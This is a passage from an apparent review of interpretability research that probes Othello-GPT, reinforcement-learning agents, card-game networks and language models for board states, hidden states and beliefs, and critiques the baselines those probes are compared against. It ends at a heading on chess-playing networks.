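Nanda and colleagues provide indirect evidence against the rival explanation, at least for the first half of the game. They found the earliest layer where the probe got all 64 squares right, and the earliest where the model's output weights picked out all the legal moves. The moves sometimes came first, but only from around move 30, and more often towards the end. When the board can be decoded at an earlier layer than the legal moves, the probe is probably not inferring the board from those moves. However, an early layer could contain the legal moves in a form that can't be decoded with the output weights.

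The policy confound is more direct in a newer study of the same network. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes to classify whether the move just played was legal and, if not, which rule it broke. The probability the model gave that move one step earlier would already provide most of the information about whether it was legal, so any claim that the activations encode the rules separately from the move prediction would need that probability as a baseline.

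### Editing the board inside the network

Both research groups also tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board that their probes find. Li and colleagues picked a disc and adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to the other colour. They then let the network finish its calculation and took as many of its top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board. They counted the illegal moves among these predictions and the legal moves missing from them. Nanda and colleagues instead simply added one of the probe's directions to the activations at every layer, using "mine" or "yours" to change a disc's colour and "empty" to erase it.

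| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that can't occur in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Every illegal move among the top predictions replaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means the network got the whole list of legal moves right on at least 95% of the edited boards. The boards that can't occur in play are a particularly good test because the network can't have learned their legal moves from its training games.

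A baseline can't provide this kind of evidence, because it shows only what the activations predict. But a successful edit can also mislead, as in the card game, where the "high card" direction represented the decision to fold. The direction for a disc in Othello might likewise represent fixed preferences for certain moves.

The opening above shows why that is unlikely. Suppose an edit turns D5 white after C5, C4, C3. White can now play B3, because doing so traps C4 between B3 and D5. If the same edit follows C5 alone, B3 remains illegal because C4 is empty. A fixed preference for B3 would be right only in the first position. To get both right, the later layers have to combine the edited disc with the rest of the board, and the low error rates suggest that they usually do.

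Being able to decode the board from a model doesn't show that the model uses it to predict moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer version of Othello-GPT that predicts legal moves about 95% of the time without using the board information that a linear probe can read from it. A four-layer version does use this information. Adding the predicted moves to the baseline wouldn't necessarily reveal this difference.

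The edits show that Othello-GPT can use a board in this form, but not that it always finds legal moves this way. In an example from Li and colleagues, the next layer changed an edited disc back to its original colour, and the edit held only after they repeated it at later layers. In the second half of the game, the legal moves often appear before the board does, but Nanda and colleagues found that edits still worked well there, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. They suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

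An edit also provides no evidence about a disc whose colour doesn't affect the legal moves, because the correct prediction is the same before and after the edit. For those discs, the only evidence is whether the activations predict their colour better than a baseline that includes the model's predicted moves.

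## Hidden automata and text planning: what an agent keeps when only reward matters

Othello-GPT learned to predict every legal move, so it needed information about nearly every disc on the board. An agent trained only for reward can ignore any difference between positions that doesn't affect its reward. For example, a robot carrying a letter to the next box makes the same move whatever the other boxes contain, so a probe for those contents could fail even if the robot plays perfectly. A probe for the next box's location could succeed merely because it detects the robot's planned move.

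### Positions an agent can treat as the same

In reinforcement learning, a rule that merges positions into groups is a state abstraction. Merging usually helps an agent find a solution faster, as Walsh, Li and Littman note in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Which positions the agent may merge depends on what the abstraction has to preserve:

| What it preserves | Condition for merging positions s₁ and s₂ |
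|---|---|
| The best policy, π* | π*(s₁) = π*(s₂) |
| The action values, Q* | Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a |
| The dynamics | R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(G given s₁, a) = P(G given s₂, a) for every action a and group G |

Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in position s and playing perfectly afterwards. R is the immediate reward and P(G given s, a) is the probability that the next position belongs to group G. An abstraction that preserves the dynamics also preserves the best policy and the action values, according to *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024).

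A target therefore leaves headroom above a baseline of exact action values only if it varies among positions that share those values.

An agent that sees the full position on every turn can merge positions with the same best action without losing reward. An agent that relies on memory may have to preserve a difference between positions that doesn't affect its best action yet but will later.

### Probing language models for each abstraction

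Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, looked for each kind of abstraction in language models. Their task, RePlace, describes a row of containers, the objects in each one and a target arrangement. The model has to write a list of actions that produces the target. It can move left or right, grab objects and put them down. Problems in the main dataset, Gripper, take two to six actions.

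The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 3.1% of the Gripper problems with two worked examples in its prompt, and 88.3% after fine-tuning on correct solutions. The researchers applied probes with one hidden layer to the activations that the model uses to predict its next action. They scored each fact by its recovery rate, which is the probe's improvement in F1 score over a frequency-based random guess, divided by the largest improvement possible.

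| Fact | Most general use in the task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | None | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| Objects in each container | Predicting the dynamics | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| Agent's location | Predicting the dynamics | 16.8% | 97.5% |
| Objects in the nearby container | Computing action values | 44.0% | 90.9% |
| Containers to visit next | Computing action values | 0.0% | 58.7% |
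| Next object to handle | Computing action values | 11.6% | 79.6% |
| Direction of the next object | Choosing the best action | 17.5% | 91.7% |

Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that fine-tuned models mostly keep what they need to reach the goal and lose the information needed to predict the world in general. The last two facts in the table together specify the best action, so a probe should be able to decode them from any competent policy. The agent's location is a more interesting case, because the same move can be right in several places. In a small transformer trained from scratch, the probe recovered 93.2% for location but only 3.5% for the next object and 53.9% for its direction, so the location score can't come entirely from a good choice of move. But it could come from the prompt, which gives the starting container and the moves so far, so this result needs an input baseline.

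Despite the low score for the contents of containers, the researchers could still recover an object's container with a score of 95.7% when they probed the activations at the words naming the object. Adding the activations that predict the next action lowered this slightly, to 93.3%. For objects in the nearby container, the same addition raised the score from 42.5% to 92.1%. A transformer can look back at earlier words, so it doesn't have to copy every fact to the place where it chooses an action. The model seems to gather the facts it needs for the next action and leave the others where they were.

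Another experiment changed which facts mattered by adding an action that paints a nearby object, where the new colour must differ from the old one. Recovery of which colours a nearby object did not have rose from 0% to 37.7%, while recovery of the objects' actual colours remained below 2%. This is good evidence that the task determines what information is available in a model when it acts. However, the newly decodable fact also determines which painting actions are legal, so it could come from the policy.

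Li, Cao and Cheung also suggest that the Othello results may reflect the policy, though this is less convincing late in the game.

Later results are mixed on whether random training data help. When Li, Cao and Cheung added random legal moves to the training solutions, average recovery of the facts needed for the dynamics fell from 30.6% to 27.4%. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 models on plans for two planning problems. Models trained on random walks, which cover more of the possible states, generally represented the problem more accurately than models trained on the best plans. Coverage may explain why the two studies' results differ, since a few detours on the way to a goal don't take a model through many new states.

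Emami and colleagues also found that some models' output probabilities separated valid from invalid actions poorly, while linear probes on the same models' activations separated them well. The activations may contain information beyond the policy, but some of the probes' advantage may come from training on labelled examples of valid and invalid actions. A fair test would also train a probe on the output probabilities.

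*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a readable program as its abstraction, which turns a game's text into a few fields, such as the current location and the places already searched. Hiding a group of fields significantly lowered the agent's success rate for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36.1 percentage points. These fields therefore help the agent, but a field can help because it records a plan or an intended action rather than the state of the game.

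Agents that must remember what they saw also favour useful facts. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate action values in maze and mountain-hike tasks. They measured the mutual information between each network's memory and the belief, which is the probability of each possible state given everything seen so far. During training, this information increased for facts that mattered to the best policy and decreased for facts that didn't. But the mutual information includes everything that the action values reveal about the belief, so it would increase even if the networks learned only the action values.

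### A hidden machine with known values

In Allchin's environment, researchers can calculate the value exactly, while in most games they can only estimate it. The agent steers a hidden automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it receives symbols. On each step, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the symbol, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step and how many steps remain, but never the state. It wins if the machine finishes in an accepting state. The symbols determine the state, so an agent with a good enough memory could always work it out.

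The best possible chance of winning from state q with r steps left follows from working backwards from the end:

V(q, 0) = 1 if q is accepting, and 0 otherwise

V(q, r) = c · max V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · mean V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

Here δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a, and c is the chance that the agent controls a step. The maximum and the mean are over all symbols.

In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1 and the agent wins if the total number of 1s is even. With one step left, an agent in control wins by choosing 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. A random symbol wins half the time. From either state, then:

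V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

With two steps left, both symbols lead to a state worth 0.75, so V is again 0.75, as it is at every earlier step. Random play wins half its games. Allchin divides each agent's success rate by the best possible rate, so random play on parity scores 0.67.

In this example, even and odd parity have the same action values when two or more steps are left, so an abstraction that preserves only those values may merge them. A recurrent agent that merged them in memory would not have the parity at the last step and would win only half its games.

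### Reward and decodable state on parity

Allchin mostly probes GRUs, a type of recurrent network. In the main test, a linear probe predicts the state from a network's activations during the agent's own play. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus that of the majority baseline.

A supervised capacity test trains the same kind of network directly on the correct states during random play, to check whether it can learn them at all. GRUs reached 100% accuracy, even on episodes four times as long as those in training, so a low probe score after reinforcement learning isn't due to the architecture. The test does need enough data. For a 20-state machine that checks barcodes, 10,000 samples were too few, but 104,000 were enough.

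The agents learned by reinforcement learning, using either A2C or the stronger PPO. The training signal was the final reward, either given in full to every step or reduced for earlier steps. The second task in the table, mod_3, is to read the symbols as a binary number and accept multiples of three.

| Training | Parity, share of best reward | Parity, probe gap | mod_3, share of best reward | mod_3, probe gap |
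|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play, no training | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full reward | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, reduced for earlier steps | 0.65 | +0.02 | 0.66 | +0.15 |
| PPO, full reward | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| PPO, reduced for earlier steps | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +0.21 |

Each result is the average of five networks. The 95% confidence intervals for PPO's two probe gaps on parity, 0.04 to 0.22 and 0.09 to 0.31, exclude zero, but both gaps are well below the roughly 0.46 that supervised training reaches. On parity, A2C played no better than chance, and probes recovered almost nothing about the state from its activations.

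A low probe score can also mean that training stopped too early. With five times as much training, A2C using the full reward rose to 0.95 of the best reward on mod_3, and its probe gap rose to +0.34. On parity, neither number improved. Allchin suggests this is because a single random symbol later in the game makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before. He shows that, for an agent that hasn't yet learned to react to later symbols, the training signal for an early action in parity is at most proportional to cˢ, where s is the number of steps left. With c at 0.5 and ten steps left, cˢ is about 0.001.

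Parity is a permutation automaton, meaning a given symbol never sends two different states to the same next state. Nothing in the sequence resets the count, so recent symbols alone don't determine the state. Allchin trained PPO agents on 153 randomly generated automata and counted a probe as failing if its average accuracy was less than halfway from the majority baseline to 100%. The probes failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 others.

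The agent earned at least 85% of the best possible reward in only two of these 106 failures, and the median was 48%. High reward without decodable state was therefore rare in this sample, which deliberately included many permutation automata and excluded tasks that random play solves. It can still happen, because a short memory can be enough to win. In an eight-step game with a similar counter for multiples of seven, where the agent controls 80% of the steps, a policy that uses only the last four symbols can earn up to 96% of the best reward.

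Allchin tested Qwen2.5 language models on that game and found no case where a model earned high reward but a probe could not decode the state. One reason is that the pretrained model already encoded much of the state. Before any training on the game, a probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.14 for guessing. The majority baseline is therefore too weak for a pretrained model, and a study of what training adds has to compare the probe's scores before and after training.

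The opposite case, decodable state with poor reward, was more common, occurring in 21 of the 153 automata. On a separate task in which the sequence has to end with 1000, the probe gap was +0.62, but the agent earned only 41% of the best reward. The last few symbols determine this automaton's state, so a probe could succeed just by decoding them. Showing that the agent encodes more than recent symbols would require comparing the probe with an input baseline that contains those symbols.

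### Steering into a few states

An agent can raise a probe's score by steering a machine into a few states, just as the agent in the card game could by choosing its opponent. Suppose a dial has five positions and starts at position 1. The environment repeatedly turns it one place left or right at random, and the agent turns it back each time. The agent only has to remember the last turn. Under this play, the dial is at position 1 half the time and at positions 2 and 5 a quarter of the time each.

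A network that stores only the last turn and who made it can identify the position every time, so its probe gap is 50 points. On a long run of random turns, all five positions are about equally common and the last turn barely helps predict the dial's position, so the same network's probe gap is close to zero. Subtracting the majority baseline doesn't prevent this error, because the agent's steering also makes the position easier to predict from the last turn.

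To remove this effect, Allchin repeated the test with probes on random play. Of the 106 automata on which the first probe failed, 102 failed again. Ten that had passed now failed, for a total of 112. On a counter for multiples of five, the share of the headroom that the probe recovered fell from 48% to 26%. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the higher scores on their own play came mostly from visiting some states more often than others.

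Random play is a reasonable test because the environment chooses half the symbols at random during training, but it doesn't rule out the action or the value as explanations.

### Using the known action values as a control

Allchin doesn't control for the agent's action or value when he scores his probes. His closest check merges states that have the same best value and the same set of best actions at every number of remaining steps. This made the target coarser for 28 of the 153 automata but changed none of the failures. The check makes it less likely that probes failed because the networks had dropped irrelevant distinctions, but it can't show whether probes succeeded by decoding the action or the value.

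The formula for V makes it possible to see where that is a risk. The value of choosing a symbol is V of the state it leads to, which gives these values for choosing 0 and 1:

| State | One step left | Two steps left | Three steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, even | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Parity, odd | 0 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| mod_3, remainder 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.56 |
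| mod_3, remainder 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.75 | 0.56 and 0.75 |
| mod_3, remainder 2 | 0 and 0 | 0.75 and 0 | 0.56 and 0.56 |

In mod_3, each state has its own pair of action values at every step. A baseline with the exact values would identify the state and leave nothing for the probe to add, so the probe gap of +0.34 might come entirely from action values. That is unlikely far from the end, where the differences between values are probably too small for a network that learns from wins and losses to estimate. With ten steps left, the two actions differ in value by less than 0.001. The baseline should therefore use the network's own value estimates instead of the exact ones.

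In parity, the exact action values carry no information about the state until the last step, so they can't explain much of a gap of 0.13 or 0.20. The agent's action still might, because when both symbols are equally good, an agent can steer back to even at every opportunity without losing reward. Its choice then reveals the parity on every step it controls, even though both choices have the same value.

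A test on parity could use positions from random play with at least two steps left. The baseline would contain the network's probability for each symbol, its value estimate, the number of steps left, who controls the step and the last few symbols. The researcher would measure what the activations add to this baseline, resampling whole episodes and repeating the analysis on several trained networks. A clear gain would show that the activations carry information about the count beyond what the baseline provides.

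The known values would also make the intervention test stricter. Allchin edits the activations along the probe's direction for another state and checks whether the agent switches to the action that the new state calls for. In seven networks that were also trained to predict the state, the agent switched in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. In five networks trained only on reward, on a task where the sequence must end with 101, it switched in 4% to 47% of cases, and in two of these the probe-based edits worked no better than random ones.

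These edits could succeed because the probe's direction encodes an action, as in the card game. We can use the table to test this on mod_3. Changing remainder 1 to remainder 2 should switch the agent's choice from 1 to 0 when two steps are left, but should only make the two symbols equally good when three steps are left. If the edit makes the agent choose 0 just as strongly in both cases, the direction probably encodes the action.

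## Poker, rummy and other games with hidden information

An agent with a perfect memory could always work out the state of Allchin's hidden machine, but this isn't possible in card games. A poker player who remembers every bet still can't be sure of the opponent's card, and can at best hold a belief, meaning a probability for each card it might be. A probe for the hidden card can be no more accurate than the evidence allows, and the belief it is meant to detect also affects the agent's action and its value.

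### A bet in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is a small form of poker played with only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The opponent moves first and can check or bet one more chip. After a bet, the agent can fold and lose its chip, or call by adding a second chip. If it calls, the higher card wins the pot.

Suppose the opponent bets with 60% of kings, 20% of jacks (as a bluff) and no queens, which is one of the optimal strategies for the first player. The agent holds the queen, so before the opponent moves, a jack and a king are equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the correct belief after the move, called the posterior:

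P(king given a bet) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

| Opponent's card | Before the move | After a bet | After a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| King | 50% | 75% | 33% |

If p is the probability of a king, a call wins two chips with probability 1 − p and loses two with probability p:

value of a call = 2(1 − p) − 2p = 2 − 4p

When the opponent has a king with probability p = 0.75, calling has an expected value of −1, the same as folding. The optimal strategy is to call at random a third of the time. The opponent then has a king in 75% of the hands where the agent calls and 75% of those where it folds, so the agent's response gives no information about the opponent's card beyond what the bet revealed.

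The response becomes informative if opponents bluff at different rates and the agent knows their habits. Suppose all of them bet with 60% of kings:

| Jacks the opponent bets with | Probability of a king after a bet | Value of a call | Best response | State value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | −1.69 | Fold | −1 |
| 10% | 86% | −1.43 | Fold | −1 |
| 40% | 60% | −0.40 | Call | −0.40 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | Call | 0 |

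The action shows only whether the agent's belief is above or below 75%. The state value gives the exact belief when the agent calls, but it is −1 whenever the agent folds. A probe that could tell 86% from 92% among the folded hands would therefore detect something beyond the action and the state value. It would still detect nothing beyond the action values, as in the original card game.

The agent's own card is another confound. Suppose the opponent still bluffs with 20% of jacks, but the agent can now hold any card. The agent always calls with the king, always folds the jack, and calls with a third of its queens. When the opponent bets, it has a king 75% of the time. This rises to 88% when the agent folds and drops to 43% when it calls. Most of that difference comes from the agent's own card, because when the agent calls, it often has the king itself, so the opponent cannot. A baseline for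 predicting a hidden card must therefore include the agent's own cards as well as its action and value.

In larger games, the value is less informative about the belief. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, prove that under a fixed policy the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the belief:

P(event) = Σ b(s) · v(s)

Here b(s) is the probability of hidden state s, and v(s) is the chance of the event in that state. An expected return has the same form. When a player holds the queen in Kuhn poker, the opponent has either the jack or the king, so the belief has one free number and the value of a call determines it. With a deck of 20 cards, the opponent could hold any of 19, so the belief has 18 free numbers and many different beliefs give a call the same value. In larger games, the action values therefore leave more of the belief undetermined.

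### Three targets that "the opponent's card" can mean

A probe for a hidden card can have any of three targets:

| Target | Source of the labels | What limits the score |
|---|---|---|
| The true card | The game engine | How much the play reveals |
| The correct posterior | Bayes' rule and the opponent's strategy | How well the activations capture the evidence |
| The agent's own belief | Its choices or reports, since nobody can observe it directly | How accurately those reflect the belief |

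Most studies use the true card as the target because the labels are readily available, but this limits the score that even perfect reasoning can reach. Against the opponent who bluffs with 20% of jacks, a perfect reasoner holding the queen would name the hidden card correctly in only 70% of hands, counting both bets and checks. Its belief would have an R² of 0.17 against the true card, compared with 1 against the correct posterior.

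Training a probe on true cards can also hide an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent takes every bet as proof that the opponent holds a king, when this is true of only 75% of bets. The agent's activations differ between bets and checks, so the probe can learn the 75% figure from the labels. It then outputs the correct posterior, although the agent's own belief is 100%. To measure that belief, a researcher could vary the price of a call and see where the agent stops calling, as long as the agent knows that the opponent didn't choose the price.

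### The opponent's hand in rummy

*IRumAI* uses the true cards as its target. In the two-player Indian rummy it studies, each player holds 13 cards from a 52-card deck and tries to arrange them into sequences and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the top card of the face-up discard pile or an unseen card from the deck, then discards one card.

The network's initial stage checks the observation for sequences and sets, and two more layers follow. The last layer has 256 activations, which feed both the policy and the value output. The probe on this layer gives each of the 52 cards a score for being in the opponent's hand. The data come from 6,000 games, 2,000 against each of three rule-based opponents, with 80% of the games used for training and the rest for testing.

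| Predictor | AUC | Average precision | Top-13 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 0.250 | 24.9% |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 0.410 | 37.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 0.481 | 47.2% |

Top-13 recall is the share of the opponent's cards that appear among the 13 cards a predictor ranks highest. Card counting finds about 4.8 of the 13, and the probe finds about 6.1. The paper concludes that the network identifies likely cards "beyond what public information alone can determine". This can't be literally true, because the network receives only public information and its own hand. The probe does better than card counting, which uses only part of that information.

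Card counting ignores which cards the opponent takes from the discard pile. Everybody sees these pickups, and until the opponent discards such a card again, it is certainly in the opponent's hand. The network's observation even includes a list of them. A recall of 37.3% is what card counting would give with about 35 equally likely cards, since 13/35 is 37%. If the opponent has kept three cards from the discard pile, a predictor can name those three and guess ten of the remaining 32:

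expected recall = (3 + 10 × 10/32) / 13 = 47%

That would account for the whole gain in recall. One kept card would raise recall only to 40%, so how much of the gain this explains depends on how many cards opponents usually keep, which the paper doesn't report. Some cards are also more likely than others to stay in a hand. Players of this game avoid holding unmatched tens and face cards, which carry a ten-point penalty each, and have good reason to keep wildcards. A linear probe can learn these tendencies from its training labels, but card counting doesn't take them into account.

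The study doesn't control for the agent's action or value, but these are unlikely to explain most of the gain because a single move and a single value estimate contain little information about 13 separate cards. The full policy is a more plausible explanation, since it includes a preference for discarding each card, and a sensible player avoids discarding cards that the opponent seems to be collecting. Before reinforcement learning, the network also learned to imitate a rule-based agent that tracks its opponent's draws and discards. The network's discard preferences may therefore indicate which cards the opponent wants.

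A better baseline would include the known pickups, the opponent's discards, the agent's hand, the 55 action probabilities and the value. It should use a nonlinear predictor, since a pickup of the eight of hearts makes the seven and nine of hearts more likely too. *IRumAI* gives no confidence interval for the probe's gain. Resampling the 1,200 test games would show whether the gain holds over new games against the same three opponents, but the gain could still differ against other players.

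### Cards that neither player has seen

In the card game Skyjo, face-down cards are hidden from every player, including their owner. Each player starts with a grid of 12 face-down cards and turns two over. Cards range from −2 to 12, and the lowest total wins. Since players haven't seen their own face-down cards, their moves can't reveal them. The best possible estimate of the total of a player's face-down cards is the number of those cards multiplied by the average value of all unseen cards.

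In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) trained two networks to play the two-player version. Both learned a model of the game and used it to search ahead. One, SkyNet, also learned to predict who would win and where each player would finish. Before making its predictions, SkyNet adds labels to its activations indicating the player whose prospects it is estimating, the player to move and the number of players, then rescales the result. Haile calls this ego conditioning.

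Haile used ridge regression to probe 44,179 decisions from 150 games. On SkyNet's activations after conditioning, R² was 0.076 for the total of the player's own face-down cards and 0.168 for the opponent's. Both values were zero or negative on SkyNet's activations before conditioning and on those of the ordinary network. Haile compares only these three sets of activations, with no baseline that uses the observation, the action or the value.

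The missing input baseline matters a great deal here. The deck has 150 cards with an average value of 5.07 and a variance of 17.9. If the number of face-down cards, n, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, its variance is 10 and its mean is 5. Ignoring the small effect of drawing without replacement, a prediction of 5.07 × n would reach

R² = (5.07² × 10) / (5.07² × 10 + 17.9 × 5) ≈ 0.74

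Even if n only ranged from 4 to 8, the result would be about 0.32. Counting the face-down cards should therefore be enough to beat both of Haile's scores comfortably. A probe for this count reached an R² of 0.845, so SkyNet's activations contain it. If the count is for the same grid, multiplying the probe's output by 5.07 would give an R² of about 0.63 for the hidden total.

The low scores are probably due more to the probes than to the network. A face-down card can stay in place for many turns, so the 44,179 decisions contain far fewer independent examples, and a probe on 512 activations can easily fit the details of particular games. Its R² on new games can then fall below zero, meaning it does worse than always guessing the average. For the true difference in score, R² was −0.334 for SkyNet and −1.062 for the ordinary network.

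Haile suggests that SkyNet retains traces of hidden information that the ordinary network loses. But the improvement appears only after conditioning, which adds labels that contain no information about the cards. These labels may help the probe by identifying whose cards count as "own". The rescaling may also help, because the effect of a ridge penalty depends on the size of the activations.

A simple count of the cards can explain scores this low, though SkyNet's value estimate and its prediction of the winner could also contribute, since a high hidden total makes a win less likely. SkyNet beat the ordinary network in 75.3% of 1,000 games, so its extra training or its conditioning helps it play, but that doesn't require a better estimate of the hidden cards.

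### Hand rank, equity and missing actions in poker

Kamel and colleagues trained a small language model on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. Each player has two private cards, and all players share up to five cards on the table, called the board. The hands are written as text, and the model learned to fill in missing pieces. Like Othello-GPT, it predicts text and has no value output. Its closest equivalent to a policy is the probability it gives each possible action when an action is the missing piece.

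One property that Kamel and colleagues probed for was hand rank, such as a pair or three of a kind. They limited the number of common hands in the data so that a probe couldn't score well by always guessing "high card". A linear probe reached about 80% accuracy and a probe with a hidden layer about 98%. They don't describe any comparison with an untrained network, the model's predicted actions, or a predictor that sees only the cards.

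The player's own cards and the board determine hand rank, and both are in the text, so hand rank isn't hidden information. The obvious rival explanation is that the model copies the cards forward and the more powerful probe works out the rank. Scores were highest in the early layers, which fits this explanation. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, pairs formed several clusters, probably according to which cards made up the pair. Kamel and colleagues interpret these clusters as a detailed concept of a pair, but copied cards would produce similar clusters. Actions are a weaker explanation, since they could hardly identify the rank 98% of the time.

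Equity, the chance that a hand will win, needs separate treatment because it is almost a value by definition. Suppose the pot holds 150 chips, a call costs 50, and there will be no more betting. Then

value of a call = 200 × equity − 50

When no betting remains, a baseline that contains the value of calling, the pot and the price of the call already determines the equity, so the activations can't add anything. With more betting to come, value and equity can differ, because a player may win by making the opponent fold or win extra chips with a good hand. They remain closely related, so a probe for equity mainly tests whether the model estimates how well a player is doing.

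The equity probe had a hidden layer and took as input activations from hands in which only player one's private cards were visible. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with equity estimated by simulation, so a linear fit would explain about 35% of the variance. The simulated equity depends only on player one's cards, the board and the number of opponents, so the most a probe could explain should be close to 100%.

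Actions are a strong alternative explanation here. The programs that generated the hands chose actions partly by simulating their equity, so a raise in the text is evidence of a strong hand. To predict a missing action, the model also needs some estimate of what prompted it. A probe could therefore recover equity from the visible cards, the earlier bets or the model's prediction of player one's next action. A suitable baseline would include all three.

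The equity probe may be more useful as a substitute for the missing value output. For example, a researcher probing this model for an opponent's private cards could add the predicted equity to the baseline. But with a correlation of 0.59, it would only partly control for value.

For the missing actions, both kinds of probe reached about 80%. These actions are the model's policy itself, since it was trained to fill in gaps like these. The notation may also make the task easier. An amount follows a bet and cards follow a showdown, but nothing follows a fold or a call. If the activations come from a point after the gap, the neighbouring text alone is enough to distinguish bets and showdowns from the rest. Kamel and colleagues report that the probes confused calls with folds, which the notation doesn't separate in this way.

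### Language models at the poker table

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, probed three general-purpose language models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Their version of Kuhn poker has three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. The models played 2,000 hands against copies of themselves. A linear probe predicted an opponent's card from the activations just before the model chose its action, and was tested on 400 hands.

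The probe predicted the opponent's card better than random guessing, a majority baseline and the model's own answer. These comparisons don't rule out that the probe is simply reading the bets. If players bet more with high cards, a predictor given the betting history and the agent's own card would also beat the first two baselines. The model's answer is useful evidence of what it believes, but it's a poor baseline for what can be inferred from the input, because a model can fail to report something obvious from its prompt. The poker comparison also doesn't control for the agent's action or value.

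Sobotka and colleagues come closer to using the correct posterior when they study how beliefs change. Under Bayes' rule, a new action a by the opponent should change the log odds between two possible cards by

log [P(a given card 1) / P(a given card 2)]

In the small game above, a bet should raise the log odds of a king over a jack by log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. To find these probabilities for a language model, the researchers gave the opposing model each possible card and recorded the probability of the action it had taken. They correlated the correct changes in log odds with the changes in the probe's output. By the third turn, the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value.

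This comparison is a stricter test than predicting the true card, because each new piece of evidence must move the belief by the right amount. But part of the decline may come from the probe. It had 1,300 training hands for 20 possible cards, or about 65 per card, so its probabilities are likely to be noisy. Training it on the correct posterior would reduce that noise, because each hand would then provide a label for every possible card.

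The study does include an input baseline for a different set of games, though only with Llama. In these games, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and the prompt gives the payoffs for each combination. The baseline is a linear predictor that uses the past actions and payoffs, the payoff rules and the round number. It nearly matched the probe at predicting how often the opponent plays A, which is easy to estimate by counting. The probe beat the baseline, which stayed at chance, on the opponent's type and on the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone.

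This shows that Llama puts those two facts into a form that a linear probe can use. However, the baseline was weak because both facts are nonlinear functions of the prompt, which a linear predictor could hardly recover. Sobotka and colleagues tried a nonlinear probe on the activations but kept the baseline linear. A nonlinear baseline would show how much the probe adds to an ordinary calculation from the same information.

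These games also weaken the link between belief and action because the payoffs are random in each game, so the same belief favours A in some games and B in others. For Llama and Qwen3, the correlation between the model's probability of playing A and the probed probability that the opponent plays A stayed below 0.15, so on a linear fit each explains at most about 2% of the variance in the other. The action alone is therefore a poor explanation for the probe's score on the opponent's strategy. The action and the payoffs together could still be informative. If A is the better choice only when the opponent plays A more than 40% of the time, a model's choice of A may indicate that it estimates that probability to be above 40%.

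In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, while predictions of the model's own action improved later, between layers 35 and 40. As with Othello-GPT, this order makes it less likely that the probe simply decodes a decision the model has already made, but doesn't rule it out. Sobotka and colleagues also report that the models often act poorly on the beliefs the probes decode, which suggests that belief and action are at least partly separate.

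### Two beliefs with the same value

The 20-card game would allow a direct test, because different beliefs can lead to the same action and value. Suppose the agent holds a 10 and its opponent has just bet. An opponent who bets only with very high or very low cards is equally likely to hold a 20 or a 1, while one who bets only with middling cards is equally likely to hold an 11 or a 9. If this is the last decision of the hand, the agent has a 50% chance of winning against either opponent, and calling has the same value.

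One could train a probe to predict whether the opponent's card is extreme or middling. The agent's action and action values can't help with this prediction if the agent estimates the values correctly. In practice its estimates may be slightly off, so the baseline should include the agent's action probabilities and estimated values, as well as its own card, the bets and simple features of the opponent's earlier play. Testing on opponents that were not in the probe's training data would show whether the probe had merely learned to recognise particular players.

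An agent trained only for reward gains nothing from distinguishing the two beliefs at the last decision, so a negative result there would be weak evidence about its general ability to do so. Probing one betting round earlier would be better, because the difference still affects how the opponent will respond to a raise. The action values may no longer match exactly, but the researcher can pair hands for which the agent's own value estimates are nearly equal and compare its activations on those.

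## Chess, Sokoban and symbolic mazes: moves not yet played or never chosen

The probes covered so far looked for facts such as an opponent's cards or the colour of a disc. Planning researchers instead probe for actions, such as a move the agent will make later or an option it rejects. The most obvious confound is the agent's current move, which often predicts the next few.

### Leela's later moves

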